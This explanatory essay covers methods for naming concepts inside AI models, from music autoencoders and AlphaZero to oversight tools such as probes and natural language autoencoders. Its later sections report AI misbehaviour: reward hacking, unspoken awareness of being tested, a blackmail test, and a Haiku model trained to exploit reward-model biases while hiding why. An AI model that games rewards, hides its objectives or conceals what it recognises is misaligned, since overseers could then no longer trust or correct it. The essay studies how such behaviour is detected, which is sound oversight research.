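The reverse problem is to start with a word and find the features that represent it. In *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) wanted to let listeners ask for music like a given song but "without guitar" or "more ambient". To do that, a search system has to identify which features to turn down or up.

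They trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on audio embeddings from CLAP and MuQ. They used joint text-audio embeddings, so the vector for a word has the same length as a feature's direction and can be compared with it. The usual way to link them, which they call cosine probing, takes the features whose directions dᵢ are closest to the word's vector z:

closeness of feature i = cos(dᵢ, z)

Guinot and colleagues first checked whether each word had a single closest feature. They took about 300 tags for genres, moods, instruments, uses and eras, and measured each tag's similarity to all 4,096 features. For most tags, the similarities followed a bell curve with a few high outliers. They counted a feature as linked to a tag if its similarity was more than four standard deviations above the average. On a true bell curve, chance would produce about one such feature for every eight tags. A tag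 usually had several, so even by this method a word usually corresponds to a group of features. The number of linked features varied widely between tags.

Choosing the closest features one by one can produce a bad group. Suppose the vector for "jazzy" is (0.8, 0.6) and the dictionary has these three features:

| Feature | Direction | Closeness to "jazzy" |
|---|---|---|
| Saxophone | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
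| A near-duplicate of saxophone | (0.98, −0.2) | 0.66 |
| Swing | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

If an inspector wants two features, closeness gives her both saxophones, and no positive mixture of them is closer to "jazzy" than the first one alone. But 0.8 × saxophone + 0.6 × swing equals the vector for "jazzy" exactly. The method that Guinot and colleagues propose finds such combinations by searching for a sparse list of scores s that reconstructs the word's vector jointly:

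minimise: distance(z, decoded s) + γ × (distance of decoded s from real audio)

The second term addresses a separate problem, which is that recordings and texts, as groups, occupy different regions of the space even though training pulls matching pairs together. The vector for "electric guitar" can therefore point in roughly the right direction without coinciding with the embedding of any guitar recording. A feature may be close to that vector because it points towards the text region, yet stay inactive when a guitar plays. Someone who checked only the feature's similarity to the word would have no reason to doubt its name. The second term keeps the solution near 10,000 real audio embeddings, which makes it more likely to use features that recordings activate.

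Guinot and colleagues compared the methods on the 20 most frequent tags in a collection of captioned music. For each tag, they trained a small classifier to detect it in recordings using only the chosen features. The AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing, when features were chosen by closeness, and about 0.65 to 0.80 when they were chosen jointly.

The classifier learned from labelled examples, so the score of 0.5 means the closest features carried almost no usable information about the tag. Many recordings with the tag activated none of them, and a classifier can learn nothing from a feature that is zero for every song. The jointly chosen features overlapped more with those that tagged recordings activated, but were still weak detectors. Rare or abstract concepts would probably do worse than these frequent tags, and Guinot and colleagues expect their method to fail on some of them.

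The researchers then used the features to edit searches. To amplify a concept, they added its scores to a song's scores and decoded the result. To suppress it, they subtracted its scores and set any negative values to zero. For the same amount of unwanted change in other tags, the jointly chosen features retrieved more songs with the requested tag, although some combinations of concept and strength still gave poor results.

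An inspector can easily catch a plausible but wrong name for a feature by playing the model recordings that have the named concept and checking whether the feature responds. The naming methods used on MusicGen avoid this mistake because they start from the clips that activate a feature. However, they can still fail to show that the concept also depends on a dozen other features.

### Features that belong together

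Some groups of features have a structure that makes them easier to name. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, used the fact that moving a C major chord up a semitone gives C sharp major, and that doing this twelve times leads back to C major. They shifted recordings up and down in pitch and trained a separate autoencoder on each of three neighbouring versions. The three autoencoders had to activate the same feature numbers at the same moment in the music.

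If feature 40 in one autoencoder responds to C major, feature 40 in the next should respond to C sharp major. Lin and Xia look for the feature in the first autoencoder whose direction is most similar to that of feature 40 in the next, and treat it as the next step up. Repeating this can produce a ring of twelve features. Once someone has named one of them by listening, they can name the other eleven from their order in the ring.

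Two music models, MuQ and MusicFM, both had rings of features for major chords and minor chords. These human concepts appeared cleanly even though nobody gave the autoencoder chord labels. MuQ also had a third ring that nobody had reported before. In a piece in B flat major, one of that ring's features was active only when the chord was E flat, which is the *subdominant* of that key, the chord on the fourth note of the scale. Musicians name a key after its home chord, the tonic, but neither model had a ring for the tonic.

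Linear probes could still detect the tonic in the activations, although less well than the subdominant. Lin and Xia suggest that the probes were assembling the tonic from information about chords. To support this, they wrote a formula that adds up the chord features with weights from music theory, and it identified the key of 64% of the songs in one collection. If they are right, someone inspecting MuQ with a probe for "tonic" would report something the probe had constructed and miss the term that fits the model better.

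This is a reasonable explanation, but the autoencoder could also have missed a tonic feature, and the study did not change any features to see what MuQ uses. The method also partly relies on human concepts. Shifting the pitch in semitones favours rings of twelve, and Lin and Xia used a chord probe trained on labels to choose which version of each autoencoder to keep.

### Sparse features compared with probes

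Lin and Xia also compared their features with supervised probes trained on the same music. The chord scores below are the percentage of playing time labelled correctly when both methods are given each chord's start and end times. The key scores are the percentage of songs whose key signature was identified correctly.

| Task | Model | Supervised probe | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of the chord | MuQ | 84.2 | 85.3 |
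| Root of the chord | MusicFM | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| Root, and major or minor | MuQ | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| Root, and major or minor | MusicFM | 80.1 | 76.5 |
| Key signature | MuQ | 54.7 | 56.9 |
| Key signature | MusicFM | 50.9 | 35.1 |

The sparse features did about as well as the probe on MuQ and worse on MusicFM. The last row uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder because MusicFM had no subdominant ring. Matching a probe with so few labels is impressive, though chords are a favourable case because their structure is so regular.

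The gap can be much wider outside music. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies probes and sparse features to a physics model that represents each event with 256 numbers. A probe predicted one property, the error in a reconstructed angle, with an AUC of 0.925, but no single sparse feature passed the researchers' tests for it. The probe had an advantage because it learns from labels and can combine all 256 numbers. Still, an inspector who finds no sparse feature for a concept can't conclude that the model lacks the information.

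An inspector is therefore usually better off using a probe for a concept she can already name and label. A sparse autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts she would not have thought to label, such as the wavering bells in MusicGen.

### Different training runs, different dictionaries

The list of features an autoencoder finds often changes when its training is repeated, which makes the list less convincing. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond SAEs* that autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries of features if they start from different random values. When this happens, some features may come from the training procedure rather than the model under inspection.

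To see when this happens, they generated artificial activations from a known dictionary and checked how much of it an autoencoder could recover. Each activation had 768 numbers and was a mixture of about 60 features. They paired the learned directions with the true ones and averaged the similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. For a TopK autoencoder, with all features equally common, the results were:

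| Features in the true dictionary | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 |

Recovery also got worse when some features were much rarer than others, as some musical concepts are. If real models behave like this artificial data, a bigger dictionary may produce more features to name but fewer real ones.

Choi and colleagues traced part of the problem to the encoder, which must estimate the scores in a single step. Their alternative replaces the encoder with a search for the best few features for each activation separately, then updates the dictionary. This method recovered the artificial dictionaries almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On real vision and language models, its separate training runs agreed more closely than those of six types of autoencoder did on average, by 17.6% for the features' directions and 35.9% for their scores.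 Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee accuracy, but on the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more also tended to be more accurate.

The MusicGen study is somewhat encouraging because several of its autoencoders learned the same features for distorted rock and string orchestra. An inspector could train a few autoencoders and trust only the features that recur. She would still have to name them, and two people might disagree on the names, as the experts did in the earlier studies of agreement.

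### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so familiar terms will misdescribe what a model represents. Their example is a unit in a language model that researchers at OpenAI called the "sentiment neuron". The name can lead people to assume that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them that it may not.

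Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary English may exist for any concept, but say that people need short words to think and talk efficiently. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat". They also accept that models may come to share our concepts as they improve towards human level, but argue that a model that surpasses people must know things that people don't. Their argument is therefore more modest than the paper's title. It supports new words as a convenience and as a guard against wishful interpretation, but doesn't show that existing words can't describe a model's concepts.

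They also propose a way to teach a model a new word. They add one word to its vocabulary and train only the vector for that word, using pairs of better and worse responses, while the rest of the model stays frozen. They tried this on Gemma, a small language model from Google:

- *Length.* When the instructions asked for answers of several hundred words, Gemma never met the limits. With a new word in place of "ensure", it did so much more often.
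- *Variety.* When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.
- *Quality.* Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Responses that the word described as extremely good averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good".

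The first two teach Gemma concepts that English already has words for. They show that a trained word can control a model better than an ordinary instruction, which is useful but doesn't help anyone understand the model. Only the third takes a concept from the model and teaches it to people. They learned that Gemma favors effusive answers and gives refusals low scores, both of which are easy to say in English.

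*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) later tested the idea more thoroughly by training new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and one-sentence answers. On average, a new word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The researchers then questioned Gemma about each word's meaning, had another model summarise the replies, and replaced the word in the prompt with the summary. These plain English descriptions closed 83% of the gap. Existing vocabulary was nearly sufficient for these concepts, which isn't surprising because the researchers had created the training examples by describing the concepts to a language model in English.

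The evidence for new words was stronger with a concept that is difficult to describe in English. The researchers trained a word for responses to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. For short answers, however, the examples worked better, by 92% to 74%.

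When asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models evidently associate "lack" with brevity in a way that people don't. This supports the premise that models and people can use the same word differently. It is also a reason for caution when a language model names features, as in the MusicGen study, because a name may mean something to the model that readers might not guess.

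### Concepts from AlphaZero

Chess allows a stronger test because a concept that people lack can lead to a move they would not play. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and plays better than any person.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions that represent such concepts. In one layer, their directions separated positions with a given piece from positions without it 99% of the time. The figure was 92% for strategic themes and 76% for terms taken from a conventional chess program. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the better strategic directions also helped it solve puzzles on the same theme, so at least some of these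 human concepts can influence its moves.

Schut and colleagues mainly aimed to find concepts that people don't have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction that was consistently stronger in the preferred line. To be kept, a direction had to pick out positions from which an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn to play better, and this removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because they resembled patterns in human games at least as much as patterns in AlphaZero's, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

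Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. Everyone also studied positions chosen for the concepts, with no comparison group, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts. When Schut and colleagues trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, they controlled for this by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's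 games.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn advance, which weakened the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The lesson on another concept, valuing space over material, didn't work. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson and missed it in another afterwards.

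The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. The researchers' best attempt at a label for one was "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not tell a player what to do. They taught the concepts through examples instead, relying on the grandmasters' ability to generalise. This supports the claim that a model can have concepts for which people have no good term, but it also shows that people can begin to learn such concepts before anyone has named them.

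## Can overseers rely on a concept vocabulary?

An overseer has to notice when a model is doing something it shouldn't, and then decide how to respond. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

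A concept vocabulary can describe most of a model's ordinary behaviour and still be of little use for oversight. Overseers need it to reveal unwanted behaviour, including kinds that nobody listed in advance. It also has to work on data unlike the examples that defined its terms, and to help people make better decisions than they would without it.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions that an overseer would like to ask about a model. One is whether the model is *reward hacking* on a given input, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. An overseer could answer this with a probe for that one concept. Another is whether the model treats users differently after inferring something about who they are, and if so, which trait makes the difference. An overseer can answer this with a fixed list of concepts only if the list's author happened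 to include the right trait.

Overseers can often read a language model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this as a reason to monitor activations directly. Doing so makes it more important to know how far overseers can trust the words used to label activations.

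### Rare problems and false alarms

Suppose 100 of 10,000 items have some unwanted property. These could be songs that a recommender ranks low because of the singer's accent, or conversations in which a chatbot cheats on a task. A detector catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Lacks the property | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
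| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (about 15%) are correct, although the detector makes few mistakes on either group. There are so many harmless items that 5% of them outnumber all the harmful ones.

If p is the share of items with the property, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of other items that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

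For the same detector, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the result depends heavily on p:

| Items with the property | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

Reward hacking is currently near the top of this table. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50 to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three common benchmarks. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes to detect it. The researchers found a direction in a model's activations by comparing its average activations on simple, artificial code examples, then searched ordinary web text for passages that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well only on speed tests, so the direction seems to represent something broader than cheating at code.

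According to Goodfire, the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the written reasoning, which is a benefit of having a detector for a single named concept. But a probe that works well where half the attempts involve cheating could be impractical where cheating is rare. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. On a collection that size, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 24 million false alarms.

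A second check can remove many of the false flags. If it keeps 90% of the true flags in the first example and 5% of the false ones, 81 true flags and about 25 false ones remain, so 77% of the flags are right. But the two checks together miss 19 harmful items, while the first alone misses 10. These figures assume that the two checks' mistakes are unrelated. If loud recordings trigger both, for example, the second will keep many of the first one's false flags.

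### When the detector finds nothing

A missing flag is fairly good evidence that an item lacks the property the detector looks for. Of the 9,415 unflagged items, 10 have the property, so the chance that an item has it falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

Suppose that another 100 items have an unlisted fault unrelated to the first property. The detector flags these items at the same rate as everything else, 5.85%, which is about 6 of them. The other 94 are among the 9,415 unflagged items, or about 1%, the same share as before anyone ran the detector. The absence of a flag therefore tells an overseer nothing about whether an item has the unlisted fault.

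An overseer could add more terms, but each would bring its own false alarms. If each of MGPHot's 58 attributes had a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the detectors' errors were independent, 95% of harmless songs would set off at least one. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% per detector. A longer list would also still cover only faults that someone has already thought of.

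### Do concept explanations help people?

Even an accurate detector is useful only if people can act on its results. Researchers often test this by measuring *simulatability*, which is how well a person can predict a model's output when given an explanation.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, with 125 people from an online marketplace for small tasks. The model sorted photographs into types of scene, such as "bedroom". Participants saw a new photograph and tried to work out which of four types the model had chosen. Some were given ten example images for each type. Others were given lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts with weights and marked which were present, and the interface added up the weights to score each type.

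| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept explanations, the researchers took the type with the highest score as the prediction. They used only photographs for which this prediction would have been right if the participant had marked every concept correctly, so participants fell about 35 percentage points short of 100% because they misjudged what was in the picture. Results varied widely between participants, which makes the advantage of less than five points over example images hard to distinguish from no advantage.

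Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. Even after participants were shown that longer lists matched the model's predictions more often, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The limit is therefore based mainly on people's preferences. People recognised a smaller share of the concepts in longer lists, but predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8.

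Trained people with more time may cope with longer lists. Pandora's analysts score hundreds of traits per song, but they spend 15 minutes or more on each song. A vocabulary could also be much longer than what an overseer sees at once if software picked out the few terms that matter for each decision. The overseer would then have to trust the software not to leave out an important term.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) later reported a larger benefit from a method that finds concepts in a text classifier without a prepared list. With this method, participants correctly predicted the classifier's output 98.3% of the time on beer reviews and 86.7% on news articles, compared with 83.3% and 78.3% with an earlier method, Concept-Shap. People had found these two tasks the hardest without explanations. The other concept-based methods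 also improved on having no explanation, though people tended to be less confident in them.

Concept explanations can therefore help people predict a model's output, and the choice of concepts makes a large difference. But overseers mostly need to notice when a model is wrong. If a classifier is usually right, someone can predict its output well by working out the correct answer, but will mispredict it exactly when the classifier fails. Greater confidence likewise helps an overseer only if that confidence drops when the model is about to make a mistake.

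Many recent tests replace the people with language models, which are cheaper. *ConSim* (2025) gives a person or a language model a description of the task, the explanation, and some examples of the inspected model's predictions, then asks them to predict its outputs on new examples. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model, with the same architecture as the inspected one, to make the predictions. It cites earlier evidence that scores from such tests correlate with people's judgements of how useful explanations are.

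This is a reasonable way to screen out bad explanations before testing the rest on people. However, a list of 32 concepts can tire a human reader but not a language model, and the model may understand a word differently from a human reader, as Gemma and Gemini did with "lack". *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both human users and language models. Its two-phase design, taken from earlier work, checks whether people predict a system's behavior better after seeing explanations, which separates what an explanation adds from what they could have guessed without it.

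Few listening studies in music have tested whether a concept vocabulary helps an overseer. The 80 people who labelled MusicGen's features judged whether a label fitted a sound, which doesn't show whether the label would help anyone catch a bad recommendation. The study of grandmasters who learned AlphaZero's concepts is closer to such a test, because they had to choose moves. They chose better moves after studying the concepts, but the study had no comparison group.

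### The same concept from different examples

An overseer also needs explanations that stay consistent when different data is used to produce them. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice, using two collections of labelled photographs. The main concepts behind "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, but plaything and road with the second. Since the classifier was the same, the difference came from the collections.

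Concept activation vectors had the same problem. The researchers trained vectors for 32 concepts on each collection, and the vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85. But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Some of the difference may be chance, since a classifier can often use any of several redundant cues. The researchers suspect that the mix of images also matters. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the photographs in one collection and 0.5% in the other.

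High accuracy on one collection doesn't guarantee that a vector represents the concept in general. Someone who trains a "gritty vocals" vector on American chart songs should test it again before using it on Indian classical music.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether a model recognises objects first and infers the room from them, as explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests. When they trained simple classifiers on a network's features, all five concepts used to explain "bathroom" were harder to detect than the bathroom itself. The model may recognise the room from its general appearance, and the objects may merely tend to appear in such rooms. This isn't conclusive, because a model could combine weak evidence about several objects, but it is a reason to test the explanation by intervention.

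### Reading activations as text

Some newer methods do without a list and translate activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models that both start as copies of the model under inspection. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector h and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ that should match h. The researchers train both to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², and report their success as

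variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is a perfect copy. The two models first train on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions the reconstructor can use, which raises the score to 0.6–0.8.

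*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that ordinary English replaces a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in these models, so nobody has to label features afterwards. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not the truth of the descriptions.

The descriptions have nevertheless been useful. Pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language, and they later found data like this. A vocabulary prepared in advance would be unlikely to include a term for "believes that this user's first language is really Russian".

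Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise that it was being tested without saying so in writing. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

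A transcript counts if any one of its descriptions mentions a test, which can inflate the result. If each description had a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and these errors were independent, about 40% of transcripts would count by mistake. The low figure for ordinary coding suggests the real error rate was much lower, at least for that kind of text. The measure also fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. They use it only to compare conditions, because a result of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

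### What text descriptions miss or invent

Free-text descriptions can miss things too. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than its written responses did. Descriptions taken at fifty random positions can easily miss one remark in a long response, but those taken right beside the remark didn't mention the suspicion either.

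What an overseer can detect also depends on the layer they read. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests models trained to keep a word secret, such as "snow" or "ship". For six of these models, a verbalizer trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer's activations than from layer 24's. A version that reads 28 layers at once was more sensitive to these words. An overseer who finds nothing in one layer therefore hasn't ruled out much about the others.

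A probe scores a concept that someone chose, but a verbalizer can make things up. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring positions. These rules may not work as well for claims about what a model believes, which can't be checked against the text as these claims were.

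Researchers can test such a claim by editing the description. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. This partial success supports the original description, but suggests that the description or the reconstruction left something out.

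Compute also limits how widely the verbalizer can be used. It writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation, which makes it impractical to read every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum for each activation, so it can run on far more data.

### Fixed features and free text in the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two approaches on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden fault. Researchers had previously trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. AI agents with different sets of tools then had to discover the cause of this behavior.

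Features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help the agents, whatever other tools they had. The features included one for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model's biases, the one concept that explained the others. Although people hadn't written this set of features, it was as fixed as a written list by the time of the audit.

Agents with text descriptions could find the cause even without access to any training data. The descriptions also helped agents that could search all the data. They didn't help agents that could search only the collection containing the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost immediately. The descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

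The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model with one planted fault. The verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. Verbalizers trained on a later layer produced descriptions that included individual biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have favoured the text descriptions.

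A probe for "exploits reward-model biases" might also have worked if someone had thought to train one. This suggests using free-text descriptions to discover problems, then fixed detectors to monitor for them. An overseer could read descriptions of a few suspicious transcripts, test the explanation they suggest, and then train a probe that uses little enough compute to run on every transcript.

### Checking a proposed vocabulary

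In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team favours working directly on practical problems and measuring progress empirically. For a concept vocabulary, this means trying it on a decision someone has to make. Such trials take a lot of work, so it makes sense to run simpler tests first.

Suppose a streaming service wants to use MGPHot's 58 attributes to decide whether a new recommender is ready for release. It could check the vocabulary in five steps:

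1. *Measure agreement on each attribute.* People who didn't train together rate the same songs, including some unusual ones. The service should trust an attribute less if agreement, corrected for chance, is below about 0.67, or if it drops sharply on the unusual songs. It can then rewrite the definition or remove the attribute.

2. *Estimate the coverage loss.* The service tries to predict the recommender's own choices, first from the attribute scores and then from its full representation. A large gap means that the attributes miss something the recommender relies on. A small gap is less reassuring if it widens when the scores are rounded to yes or no, because the exact scores may have leaked other information. The service should also measure the gap separately for rare kinds of music, where a large loss would barely affect the average.

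3. *Change one concept and see whether the choices change.* For "female vocals", the service could patch activations between matched recordings of a man and a woman. Trust should fall if the recommendations barely change, or if a random push of the same size changes them as much. It should also fall if two vectors for "female vocals", trained on different collections, have different effects.

4. *Look for a pattern in what is left over.* Suppose the attributes fail to predict the recommender's choice for 80 of 1,000 songs, and a tenth of all the songs date from before 1970. If age had nothing to do with the failures, about eight of them would be that old. If 60 are, the recommender probably uses the song's age or something closely related to it, and the vocabulary has no term for this. The service can also sort the failures by artist or language, or use a sparse autoencoder to look for patterns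 that nobody suspected. Any strong pattern should lower trust, especially one that nobody can name. Finding no pattern is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed it.

5. *Try the vocabulary on people with a real decision to make.* Reviewers decide whether to release several versions of the recommender. Researchers have planted faults in some of them, including at least one fault that no attribute describes. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, see attribute explanations, and the rest see only example songs and recommendations. Trust should fall if the explanations don't lead to better decisions, or if they make reviewers more confident but no more accurate. The most worrying result would be that reviewers with explanations approve the version with the unlisted fault more often than reviewers without them.
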